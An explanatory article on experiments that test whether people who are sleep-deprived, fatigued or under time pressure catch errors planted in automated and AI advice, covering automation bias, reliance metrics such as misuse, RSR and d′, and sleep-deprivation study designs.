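# Testing human-AI teams under fatigue, sleep deprivation and time pressure: how experiments reveal when AI errors go unnoticed

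## What the experiments test, and two predictions about tired people

People who work with an AI system often have to catch its errors, including at night, in a hurry or at the end of a long shift. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, test how well people do this by putting them in such conditions, giving them some advice that is wrong on purpose (a planted error), and recording whether they notice. For example, an operator might be watching over a spacecraft's life-support system at five in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. Each time an alarm has sounded that night, a diagnostic aid has named the fault correctly. Now the alarm sounds again and the aid names a leaking valve, but the valve is fine. The gauges that would show this are a mouse click away, and researchers want to know whether she will open them before she orders the repair.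 A Berlin laboratory staged nearly this scene with engineering students.

Many people would guess that she skips the gauges, but a serious theory of performance under strain gives reason to expect the opposite. Much of the research tests which prediction is right.

### The terms

AI advice is any output of an automated system that a person can accept or reject, such as a diagnosis, a route, a drafted paragraph or an alarm. An alarm that stays silent also counts, because people take the silence to mean that all is well.

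Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. It can lead to commission errors, which are actions based on wrong advice, and omission errors, which are failures to act because the system gave no warning. A driver makes a commission error when she follows her navigation system's directions past a "road closed" sign. She makes an omission error when she reverses into a low post, plainly visible in her mirror, because the parking sensor did not beep. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a more serious commission error from a 1992 aviation study. During a simulated engine fire, 75% of pilots using an automated checklist followed its instruction to shut down the engine that was not burning. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

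An error of either kind shows bias only if contrary evidence was within reach. Jovchevski and colleagues include this condition in their concept of automation bias and exclude mistakes by people with unreasonable workloads. The condition matters for experiments because a time limit too short for opening the gauges would produce many commission errors but no evidence of bias. Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish people who never consult the contrary evidence (weak automation bias) from people who attend to it and follow the machine anyway (strong automation bias). More checking would not help an operator with strong bias, who opens the gauge, reads it correctly and decides that the aid must be right.

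Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its real error rate warrants. A bookkeeper is complacent, for example, if she reviews the software's entries once a year when it misfiles something every week. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, report that most definitions have three parts: a person monitors an automated system, monitors it less than some norm requires, and performs worse as a result. Under the third part, someone who skips every check for a year doesn't count as complacent if the aid happens not to err. Some researchers therefore compare a person's rate of checking with an optimal rate, whether or not anything went wrong. By that standard, someone who seems lazy may be right to check less often if the aid is very reliable and they have three other jobs to do. Consistent with this, the review *Complacency and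 bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

Researchers disagree about whether complacency and automation bias are distinct. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, use the terms interchangeably. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish them by the kind of failure. They looked at an aid's first failure after a run of correct advice, and compared incorrect advice, which they tie to automation bias, with missing advice, which they tie to complacency. Keeping the terms separate seems safer, because sleep loss might change how people respond to a wrong diagnosis without changing how they respond to missing advice, and using one term for both would hide that difference.

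Verification means looking at independent evidence before accepting advice, such as opening the rain radar before trusting an app that forecasts a dry afternoon. Experimenters measure it by recording what a person opens and for how long. The measure is good but imperfect, because people can look without taking anything in. Merritt and colleagues describe two unsuccessful attempts to cure complacency by moving the monitoring display to the centre of the screen.

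The terms "misuse" and "disuse" come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation*, where misuse means over-reliance on automation and disuse means neglect of automation that would have helped. As measures, misuse is the share of wrong advice that a person accepts, and disuse is the share of correct advice that they reject. If a translation app gives a traveller four wrong translations and twenty right ones, and he accepts three of the wrong ones and rejects two of the right ones, his misuse is 75% and his disuse is 10%. Both figures are necessary because a traveller who rejected every translation would have no misuse but would get no benefit from the app.

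### Five states that pass for fatigue

"Tired" and "under stress" cover at least five conditions, and an experimenter can produce each of them without the others.

- Sleep loss is a shortage of sleep. It grows with time awake (the hours since the person last slept), and a coffee break does not remove it.
- Time on task is how long the person has been doing the task without a break, so a well-rested person can have a lot of it by noon.
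- Workload is how much the tasks demand at a given moment, and it can be extreme in the first minute of a shift.
- Time pressure is a limit on decision time short enough to change how the person decides. A generous deadline does not qualify.
- Acute stress is a short-lived reaction to threat or high stakes, and it can strike someone who has little to do and plenty of time to do it.

Real emergencies combine several stressors. *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance*, a literature review on pilots, describes crews who must carry out rarely practised procedures under high workload and time pressure, with ambiguous indications. If such a crew follows a wrong instruction, nobody can tell afterwards which of these conditions caused the mistake.

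The effects of stressors vary by task and do not simply add up when stressors are combined. Sauer's (1997) thesis on work during long spaceflights, *Human Skill Maintenance in Complex Work Environments*, reports that noise is likely to harm complex verbal reasoning but may improve performance on a simple checking task. Noise also tends to increase errors, often without affecting speed. Sleep deprivation and noise each tend to harm performance on certain tasks, but when both are present, sleep deprivation tends to reduce the harm from noise. A result about people who have missed a night's sleep is therefore weak evidence about people who have ten seconds to decide, even if both groups would call themselves exhausted.

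### Saving effort or protecting the task

Most people would naturally predict that impaired people save effort by checking less. This prediction rests on the "cognitive miser" hypothesis, which holds that people make decisions with as little mental effort as they can. Following automated advice takes less effort than looking and thinking for themselves. Romeo and Conti, drawing on an earlier review, name cognitive overload as the most important factor that keeps users from verifying such advice. The same reasoning would apply to an operator at five in the morning. She can put in less effort, the aid has been right all night, and checking the gauges seems like the least risky task to skip.

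The rival prediction comes from the compensatory control model, which the psychologist Bob Hockey developed in the 1990s. According to *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel*, when a person knows a task well and is under little stress, an automatic level of control keeps performance up with almost no effort. A second component, the effort monitor, detects when the demands exceed what automatic control can handle. It then brings in a higher level, the supervisory controller, which has to find a response.

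*Quantifying the Motivational Effects of Cognitive Fatigue Through Effort-Based Decision Making* describes that response as a choice. A person who considers the goal important enough can put in extra effort and accept the discomfort that comes with it. Otherwise, she can lower the goal or give it up. The capacity for extra effort is limited, so under long or intense strain, performance on the main task eventually suffers. Before it does, attention narrows, people do worse on peripheral tasks, and they fall back on easier strategies in work that matters less to them.

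Sauer, whose thesis Hockey supervised, sorts the possible results into four patterns:

1. Performance on the main task drops. This is rare at work, where a serious breakdown costs too much.
2. People adjust their strategy. They lower their goals or use a less effortful method, and the decline shows up in secondary tasks.
3. Nothing measurable gets worse, but the person pays for it in effort and bodily strain.
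4. The cost appears only afterwards, as a preference for low-effort methods on a sensitive test at the end of the session.

Sauer's own experiments fit this model reasonably well. He ran six, three in the laboratory and three in the field, with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The main tasks were to keep the cabin's air within limits and to diagnose faults, and the secondary ones included responding to warning signals and remembering to do something later. Performance on the main tasks rarely suffered under conditions such as sleep deprivation, noise and isolation. Certain secondary tasks and the way people sampled information were much better indicators of strain. The results support the model, but they don't show what a tired person does with a wrong diagnosis, because Sauer did not vary whether the advice was right.

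The model's rival prediction is that the operator works harder to protect the repair, neglects the minor tasks, and may check the aid more than she would at noon. The prediction about checking holds only if she regards it as part of the main task. If she regards it as optional, the same model allows her to drop it to save effort (Sauer's second pattern), and the two predictions are then the same. Sauer concedes that the model does not predict the detailed pattern of decline, because the individual largely controls where the effort goes. Instructions therefore matter a great deal. Warning people to check every diagnosis probably makes checking part of the main task, which should make them more likely to keep doing it when tired.

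The predictions still differ in what an experimenter should see, comparing impaired people with rested ones:

| What the experimenter records | If people save effort | If people protect the main task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent evidence opened before accepting advice | Less | As much, or more |
| Planted errors accepted (misuse) | More | No more, perhaps fewer |
| Secondary tasks | Little change, since skipped checks free some attention | Slower or less complete |
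| Effort that people report | The same or lower | Higher |

Some results have more than one explanation. Sleepy people are slow, so a longer pause before accepting advice could mean careful checking or just sluggishness; the number of gauges they open is a better guide. If misuse falls but disuse rises, people may have become suspicious of everything without getting any better at spotting errors. Good performance on the main task while the aid is right doesn't show that operators are checking it, since an operator who accepts every diagnosis unread will do very well until the first failure. Sauer notes that a systematic search and trial and error can take equally long to fix a fault, so an operator under strain could switch from one to the other without any change in her repair times.

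### From fault messages to AI text

Much of this research used conventional aids, such as alarms, checklists and diagnostic messages from a fixed list. According to Romeo and Conti, earlier reviews of automation bias dealt with traditional computer aids, and research on AI at work remains limited. They found 35 eligible studies from 2015 to early 2025.

The older findings are still relevant to AI advice because the person is in much the same position, with a recommendation, some independent evidence, limited attention and responsibility for the outcome. The basic effect also occurs with AI in at least one demanding setting, mammogram reading. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong AI recommendations made radiologists of every level of experience less accurate. The effect doesn't depend on doing several tasks at once, since other researchers have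 found automation bias in single-task work such as computer-assisted reading of heart traces.

Results from experiments with fault messages are least certain to apply when the advice is a page of fluent text. A fault message contains one claim, and an experimenter can list every gauge relevant to it. A summary written by a language model may contain twenty claims, with nothing in the prose to mark the one that is false. Readers may also mistake good writing for good evidence, but experiments with fault messages cannot show whether they do. Explanations from the system are not a dependable remedy. Romeo and Conti conclude that they often fail to make decisions more accurate, and that they can strengthen misplaced trust when they are too technical or too simple.

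The effort a check takes is probably the most important difference. Romeo and Conti report from earlier literature that undue trust becomes more likely as automation gets harder to verify. Hockey's model may explain why tiredness could make this worse. A tired person who cares about the result can make the extra effort when a check takes one click, but if she has to trace a claim through three long documents, she may lower her goal and settle for a summary that reads well. So it is quite possible that tired people check a fault message more carefully than rested people do and check a generated report less carefully.

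## Planting AI errors and measuring whether people notice them

An experimenter who records only people's decisions cannot tell whether tired people check advice more or less than rested people, because the checking happens before the decision. Suppose the operator in the life-support example orders a repair on a valve that works. She may never have opened the gauges, she may have opened them without noticing that they contradicted the diagnosis, or she may have noticed the contradiction and followed the aid anyway. Her repair order looks the same in all three cases, but a rule that makes operators open every gauge would help her only in the first.

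### Three ways to miss an error

Skipped checks are the easiest to detect. The simulator hides each gauge until the operator clicks on it, and the experimenter compares her clicks with a list of the readings that would expose the planted error. When the evidence is always on the screen, an eye tracker provides a similar record.

The experimenter can find out whether she took in what she looked at by freezing the task right after her decision and asking what the gauges showed. If she can't say, or if she describes readings that would fit the wrong diagnosis, she probably missed the conflict. If she describes them correctly, she saw the conflict and still sided with the aid, which Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias.

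| What the person did | Click or gaze log | Confidence in the decision | Answers after the freeze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never opened the evidence | Necessary readings are missing | Could be high or low | Cannot report the missing readings |
| Opened it but missed the conflict | Complete, with the usual time on each reading | Probably as high as when the advice is right | Wrong or incomplete |
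| Saw the conflict and followed the advice | Complete, perhaps with extra time | Probably lower | Correct |

Confidence ratings are the weakest of these measurements because a person who trusts the aid completely may follow it against the gauges without feeling any doubt. Ratings are more useful over many decisions, because researchers can then calculate metacognitive sensitivity (how well a person's confidence separates their correct decisions from their wrong ones), as a navy study of sleep loss did.

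### How experience with an aid changes checking

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, combined click logs with questioning in the Berlin simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The operator can check the aid's diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and history graphs, which each stay visible for ten seconds. Two to four readings are enough to confirm most diagnoses, but for the most complex faults she must also intervene in the system and watch what happens. Meanwhile, she has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears.

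Their first experiment had 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. One group diagnosed every fault by hand, and the other three each had a different aid. The first aid only gave a diagnosis, the second also listed the repair steps, and the third carried out the steps once the student confirmed. The aids were right 18 times in a row and then wrong once. All the aided students knew that the aid was imperfect, and the experimenters had told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

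Of the 42 aided students, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, while only 1 of the 14 unaided students misdiagnosed the same fault. The type of aid made no significant difference. Yet 11 of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to catch the error. Students who caught it spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because something looked odd, while those who missed it spent the usual time. This suggests that they looked at the readings without noticing the conflict, but the evidence is indirect, since a student could also notice a conflict and dismiss it within a second.

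The second experiment, with 88 students, tested this more directly. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis. A questionnaire then asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened and how those readings related to each other. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis:

- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened all of them but could not report them correctly. Three of these remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when the flow was actually far too low.
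- One knew all the contradictory readings, followed the aid anyway and could not give a clear reason.

Only 4 of the 77 students who caught the error had similar memory gaps, so ordinary forgetting is an unlikely explanation. The three students may still have read the flow correctly and then remembered it in a way that fitted their decision. Eleven people are too few to show how common each kind of error is, though strong automation bias was clearly not the main problem.

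The same experiment varied the students' earlier experience with the aid. Half of them saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start. All of them then saw 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one.

| Followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

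An earlier failure reduced commission errors from 9 of 44 to 2 of 44. The length of the run of correct diagnoses made no significant difference, which fits poorly with the idea that people grow more complacent with each one. In the two groups that worked longest with the aid, students who had experienced a failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others.

A single failure sharply reduced the students' trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Even then, the students kept checking nearly everything. An experimenter who measured only trust would have wrongly concluded that the effect of the failure had worn off.

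### What to plant and what to tell people

These results make it hard to choose how many errors to plant. Planting a single error after a long correct run tests whether people notice an aid's first failure, which is probably the situation most people who work with a reliable aid are in. But it gives only one yes-or-no answer per person, so the study needs many people to have enough statistical power. Planting many errors gives a detection rate for each person, but once someone notices an error, the rest of their results come from a person who has learned that the aid fails.

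The share of advice that is deliberately made wrong varies widely between studies. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), the aid gave inaccurate information on either 35% or 10% of 120 missions. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), half of the advice was wrong. That is an efficient way to collect errors, but people would be right to distrust a real product that was wrong half the time, and few would keep using it.

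The experimenter must also decide how hard the error should be to find. In the life-support simulation, the readings unequivocally contradicted the wrong diagnosis. Haduong and Smith asked people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which unaided people are right about 55% of the time. They chose it so that prior skill would not affect how people used the advice. It is a poor task for studying vigilance, though, because a person who receives wrong advice about a review has hardly any evidence to warn her. Testing the task on unaided people is a good way to find out whether it offers enough evidence.

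Planted errors can be informative even when they do no harm. Gegoff and colleagues used a task in which the aid recommended one of two uninhabited vehicles for a mission. The aid could overlook a hazard such as a thunderstorm, or miscalculate its effect, and still recommend the right vehicle. Participants chose a vehicle and also said whether the aid's information was accurate. The extra question identifies people who accept a correct recommendation without noticing the faulty reasoning behind it. They would presumably also accept the wrong vehicle when the same flaw led the aid to recommend it.

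Experiments that plant errors also need a record of what people looked at. In a study by Gegoff and colleagues, when the aid displayed its calculations in detail, participants rejected 76% of its wrong recommendations if it was 65% reliable, but only 65% if it was 90% reliable. The researchers could not tell whether people had stopped looking at the calculations or had looked without understanding them. They suggest that future studies use eye tracking or hide the information until people uncover it.

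Warning participants that the aid can err changes how researchers can interpret a missed error. In that study, participants with the less reliable aid were told beforehand that errors might be relatively common, and the others were told that errors would be occasional. A warning makes it fairer to call someone complacent for accepting the aid's output unchecked, because they had a reason to check. It may also make participants more watchful than people at work, who probably heard their last warning during training. But in the Berlin experiments, 18 of 42 students followed the first wrong diagnosis despite an explicit warning.

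Feedback has a similar effect. If people learn after every decision whether the aid was right, they find out about each planted error, even if they missed it. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers gave such feedback to 132 people who identified objects in distorted pictures. An AI assistant made people more accurate even when it was less accurate than they were. The researchers attribute this partly to the feedback, and partly to people's familiarity with everyday objects and to the confidence ratings, which may have made them think more carefully.

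They also conclude that their participants showed no automation bias, but their test was lenient. They compared participants with a hypothetical person who always chooses the AI's answer, so someone who accepted half of its wrong answers could still look unbiased. Haduong and Smith, by contrast, withheld feedback after two practice reviews to hold trust constant. This only partly works, because people who notice errors may still lose trust, and people who miss them may come to believe that the aid never fails.

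### Whether long series make people careless

Many experiments give people dozens of similar decisions in a row, though few jobs work quite that way. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested whether this practice itself causes overreliance. Participants read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options, with an AI prediction shown above the text. Each set of five biographies contained one wrong prediction, so the researchers could track overreliance from set to set. Some participants completed all ten sets in one sitting, while others received them one at a time, at least an hour apart. The analysis included 47 people.

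Misuse generally rose over the series while the time per biography fell. For people who worked in one sitting, the fitted line for misuse rises by about 1.5 percentage points per set, or about 13 points from the first set to the last. Their average time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10.

Short sessions did not clearly prevent the rise in misuse, so long sittings may not have caused it. Among people who had short sessions, misuse fell slightly for those who saw no explanations of the predictions but rose for those who did. The short-session groups also accepted more wrong predictions overall in one analysis, though the difference was not significant in another. Having ten sessions annoyed many of them, so the condition meant to be less tiring may not have been. Zhang and colleagues leave the question open, and point out that people may come to trust an AI more as they use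 it, whatever the schedule.

It is unclear why misuse rose in this study when the long correct run made no difference in Berlin. One possible reason is that students in the life-support task soon found out if they had missed an error, because the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair order. Zhang and colleagues describe no comparable signal for a mislabelled biography. In research on fatigue, rested people should work through the same series as tired people, with the planted errors spread over its whole length. Otherwise an effect of the series could be mistaken for an effect of sleep loss.

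### Formulas for reliance

Researchers summarise the resulting decisions in many ways, and some common summaries hide missed errors. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, a figure that doesn't depend on whether the AI was right. Thirteen reported overreliance but only eight reported underreliance, so at least five gave the reader just one side. Misuse (wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice) and disuse (correct advice rejected ÷ all correct advice) require only the final decisions. The other main measures also require a first judgement or estimate:

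- Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)
- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person was wrong at first, the AI was right and the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person was right at first, the AI was wrong and the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

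For numerical estimates, weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the AI's. If a traveller guesses that his suitcase weighs 20 kg, an app estimates 30 kg and he settles on 25 kg, his score is 0.5. A score of 0 means he ignored the app, and 1 means he adopted its estimate. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. Researchers also have to calculate it separately for planted errors, because a score of 0.5 is too low when the app is right and too high when it is badly wrong.

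Measuring RSR requires a judgement made before the person sees the AI's advice, because the person and the AI can make the same mistake independently. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans, each either healthy or diseased, on which the AI's advice is wrong. On her own she gets 70 right. After seeing the advice she keeps 56 of those 70 answers, so her RSR is 80%. On the other 30 scans she and the AI agree on the wrong answer, and she has no reason to change it. Her misuse is 44%, because she ends up with the AI's wrong answer on these 30 scans and on the 14 where she abandoned a correct one.

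Now suppose that after a night without sleep she gets only 50 right on her own and keeps 40 of them. Her RSR is still 80%, but her misuse has risen to 60%. She reads scans less well but responds to conflicting advice exactly as before. Without a record of her first judgements, nobody could tell this apart from a growing dependence on the AI.

RSR has its own weakness, particularly with tired people, because it counts only the cases a person got right at first. If a radiologist gets 70 scans right when rested and 50 when tired, the 50 are probably easier on average. She might keep her answers on easy scans and accept the AI's wrong advice on harder ones, and her RSR would not show it. The number of cases can also become very small. Haduong and Smith gave each person four pieces of wrong advice in each condition. Since people judge such reviews correctly only about half the time, each person's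 RSR would rest on about two reviews.

A study should report RAIR and RSR together, because one can rise while the other falls. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations based on features of the case. But people who saw examples had a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. The examples apparently made the AI more persuasive whether or not it was right.

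### How asking for a first judgement changes behaviour

Twenty of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis asked people to decide before they saw the advice. This lets researchers calculate RAIR and RSR, but it interferes with the behaviour under study. Someone who first has to diagnose a fault alone must open at least some of the gauges, so she can't accept the aid's diagnosis without having looked at anything. A researcher who used this design to test whether tired people skip checks would prevent one of the most important ways of skipping them.

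Making a first judgement may also make people stubborn. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. When people's initial choices conflicted with the AI's, they adopted its advice in only 34% of the cases where it was correct and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Committing to an answer first could be one reason, but they may just have trusted their own judgement more, and the analysis did not compare them with people who had made no initial choice.

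Tejeda Lemus and colleagues call the procedure somewhat artificial and note earlier evidence that independent assessment reduces overreliance. In their own experiment, the AI's answer was on the screen from the start. In each of four rounds, people judged 48 pictures with the assistant and then 16 without it, and the researchers used the unaided pictures to estimate what people would have decided alone. This design seems better for studying fatigue, because it leaves people free not to check the AI's answer and still measures their unaided skill at several points in the session. However, the researchers don't know what a person would have answered alone on a particular AI-assisted picture, so they cannot calculate RSR directly.

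### Sensitivity and the readiness to reject

Misuse can rise because people become more willing to accept advice in general, or because they become worse at telling good advice from bad. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing decisions under uncertainty, separates these two causes. It assumes that every piece of advice arouses some suspicion, and that people reject advice when their suspicion exceeds a threshold. Wrong advice arouses more suspicion on average, but the ranges for right and wrong advice overlap.

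Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion aroused by wrong advice and that aroused by correct advice. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives the general definition, which measures this distance in standard deviations. The criterion, c, describes where the person sets the threshold for rejecting advice. Calculating d′ and c requires only two rates, H and F. H is the share of wrong advice that the person rejects (1 minus misuse), and F is the share of correct advice that the person rejects (disuse).

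d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. With these definitions, a higher c means the person rejects the AI's advice less often. Berger and colleagues define a hit as following correct advice, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so it helps to check how each paper defines a hit before comparing their values of c.

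In a hypothetical experiment, three groups each decide 1,000 cases, and the AI gives each group wrong advice on 100 of them. Each case has only two possible answers, so anyone who rejects wrong advice chooses the right answer.

| | Rested | Tired group A | Tired group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong advice rejected, of 100 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Correct advice rejected, of 900 | 90 | 36 | 180 |
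| Misuse | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Disuse | 10% | 4% | 20% |
| d′ | about 1.5 | about 1.5 | about 0.6 |
| c | about 0.5 | about 1.0 | about 0.5 |
| Cases decided correctly | 870 | 904 | 760 |

For the rested group, H is 0.60 and F is 0.10. Their z values are 0.25 and −1.28, so d′ is 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.5, and c is (1.28 − 0.25)/2, or about 0.5.

Both tired groups miss 60 errors, so they would look identical in a study that reported only misuse. Group A can still tell good advice from bad as well as the rested group can, but it accepts advice more readily. Group B is about as ready to reject advice as the rested group, but much worse at telling which advice to reject. Urging people to be more sceptical might well restore group A to its rested level. Group B would catch some more errors but reject even more good advice, and these people probably need sleep or clearer evidence instead. The simple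 rate of agreement is misleading here, because group B agrees with the AI less often than the rested group does (78% of the time against 85%) but misses more errors.

Sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c) don't measure whether people opened the evidence. Suppose an operator accepts a third of all diagnoses without opening the evidence and treats the rest as a rested person would. She would reject 40 wrong diagnoses and 60 correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.2 and a c of about 0.9. This looks mostly like a change of threshold. Researchers would need a click log to see that she had only skipped checks.

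Small numbers of planted errors are also a problem, because z is infinite for a rate of 0% or 100%, and a person who meets five planted errors may well catch all of them. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. Five out of five then becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. But with a single planted error the corrected rate can only be 25% or 75%, and these values depend more on the correction than on the person's performance. A first-failure experiment can therefore compare the proportions of people who caught the error, but it cannot give a meaningful d′ for each person.

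Pooling everyone's decisions into one calculation creates a different risk. If sleep loss makes half the group more trusting and the other half more suspicious, the pooled d′ can fall even though nobody has become worse at telling good advice from bad.

### Comparisons with the AI alone and with unaided people

The AI in the example is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, so a person who accepted every answer unread would score higher than the rested group, which gets 870 right. Group A, which went a night without sleep, gets 904 right. Judged by accuracy alone, losing sleep appears to have improved performance.

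Whether the rested group really did better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and in signal detection theory the best threshold depends partly on these payoffs. Group A misses 20 more errors than the rested group but rejects 54 fewer pieces of good advice. The rested group therefore does better only if a missed error does more than 2.7 times as much harm as a needless rejection, which is very likely true in a space capsule.

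The ranking also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If half of the advice were wrong and people rejected the same shares as before, the rested group would be right 75% of the time and group A 68%. A reader who doesn't know the AI's accuracy cannot tell whether a group's readiness to accept advice was sensible.

When most of the advice is correct, an overall score can improve even if people catch no more errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), plain-language explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the form of the advice. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

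The other comparison is with unaided people, because people would get some hard cases wrong even without the AI. In the first Berlin experiment, only one of the 14 students who diagnosed faults by hand got the critical fault wrong, so the difficulty of the fault explains little of the 18 commission errors among the aided students. Gegoff and colleagues had no unaided group and list this among their limitations. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, advice made people about 5.5 percentage points more accurate than unaided people when the AI was right, and about 5.3 points less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so advice improved accuracy overall.

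In a study of fatigue, the unaided people must be as tired as the aided ones. Suppose again that the AI gives wrong advice in 100 cases, and that without it rested people would get 20 of them wrong and tired people 45. With the AI, the rested group gets 40 wrong and the tired group, group A, gets 60. The tired group still misses more errors, but the advice added only 15 mistakes for them, compared with 20 for the rested group. A researcher who had tested unaided people only when they were rested would have blamed the whole increase from 40 to 60 on blind trust in the AI.

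## How sleep loss is produced and checked in an experiment

To find out whether tired people handle bad advice differently from rested people, researchers have to make people tired by a known amount and confirm that they did. They can keep people up all night, shorten their sleep for a week, test them at an hour that doesn't suit them, or recruit them at the end of a night shift. These methods produce different states because alertness depends both on the time of day and on how long a person has been awake.

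### Time awake and the body clock

Sleep researchers usually explain alertness with the two-process model. Borbély (2022), who originated the model, describes its two processes in *The two-process model of sleep regulation*. Sleep pressure rises while a person is awake and falls during sleep, and the body clock generates a daily rhythm. In his original version, a person's tendency to fall asleep at any moment is the sum of sleep pressure and this rhythm.

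Sleep pressure rises quickly at first and then levels off. Dijk (2026), in *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model*, gives 18.2 hours as the time constant in the 1984 version of the model. After t hours awake, sleep pressure has covered this share of the distance from its level at waking to its ceiling:

share covered = 1 − e^(−t/18.2)

That comes to about 20% after 4 hours awake, 58% after 16 and 67% after 20. For someone who got up at 8 a.m., sleep pressure therefore rises only a little between midnight and 4 a.m. If she is much less alert at 4 a.m. than at midnight, the body clock is probably the main reason.

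According to Dijk, the body clock's push towards wakefulness is strongest at about 10 p.m. and weakest at about 6 a.m. He also reports that the effect of time awake depends on the time of day. In one experiment, people matched symbols to digits at different hours and after different lengths of time awake. Even 25 hours awake made little difference at 10 p.m., but at 6 a.m. people did fairly well after 5 to 10 hours awake and very badly after 20 to 25.

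Now suppose an experimenter tests operators at noon, 4 hours after they got up, and again at 4 a.m., when they have been awake for 20 hours. If they miss more planted errors at 4 a.m., the cause could be the time awake, the hour or the combination. To separate these, the experimenter needs four conditions:

| | Tested at noon | Tested at 4 a.m. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 hours awake | Got up at 8 a.m. | Got up at midnight |
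| 20 hours awake | Got up at 4 p.m. the day before | Got up at 8 a.m. the day before |

The simple experiment has only the top-left and bottom-right conditions. The other two are hard to produce in a single day. To get up at midnight after a full sleep, a person has to sleep through the evening, when the body clock promotes wakefulness most strongly, so she would probably sleep badly and arrive tired.

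A forced desynchrony experiment solves this by putting people on a day so long or so short that the body clock cannot follow it. In *Circadian regulation of slow waves in human sleep*, participants lived on a 28-hour day, with 9 hours 20 minutes for sleep and 18 hours 40 minutes awake. Their bedtime moved four hours later each cycle while their body clocks kept to roughly 24 hours. Over six cycles, or one week, they went to bed at six times spread evenly around the clock, so the researchers could compare participants at different times of day after the same number of hours awake.

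This design takes a lot of time. In *Performance and Alertness after combined exposure to chronic and acute sleep loss*, ten volunteers lived in the laboratory for 65 days, and ten people are far too few for a first-failure experiment. *Within-subjects ultra-short sleep-wake protocol for characterising circadian variations in retinal function* describes a shorter version that takes 40 hours. People alternate between 2.5 hours awake and a 75-minute nap. The naps keep sleep pressure low, which isolates the effect of the body clock.

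The simplest way to isolate the effect of time awake is to keep people awake overnight and test them at the same hour on both days. Lo, Groeger and colleagues did this with 36 people in *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* (2012). The body clock was at the same point in both tests, so it could not explain the difference in performance, though practice still could. For research on AI advice, this design is probably the best compromise, provided that a rested group also takes the test on both days.

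### Four ways to get tired participants

| Method | What it imitates | What it costs | What it confounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A night without sleep | An emergency, or a first night shift after a normal day | A long supervised session | Time awake with the hour, and with practice if the tired session comes last |
| Several short nights | A working week with too little sleep | A week or more, in the laboratory or with wristbands at home | At home, sleep loss with extra coffee, naps and changed routines |
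| A test at a bad hour | An early start or a late finish | Little more than a questionnaire and an awkward appointment | The hour with time since waking, and often with a short night |
| Recruitment after night shifts | The real working condition | Cooperation from employers and exhausted staff | Sleep loss with workload, job stress, caffeine and the kind of person who stays in night work |

The most common method is to keep people awake all night because, as the review *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* (2022) notes, total sleep deprivation often produces large effects in less time than sleep restriction does. The Berlin and navy experiments on faulty advice both used this method.

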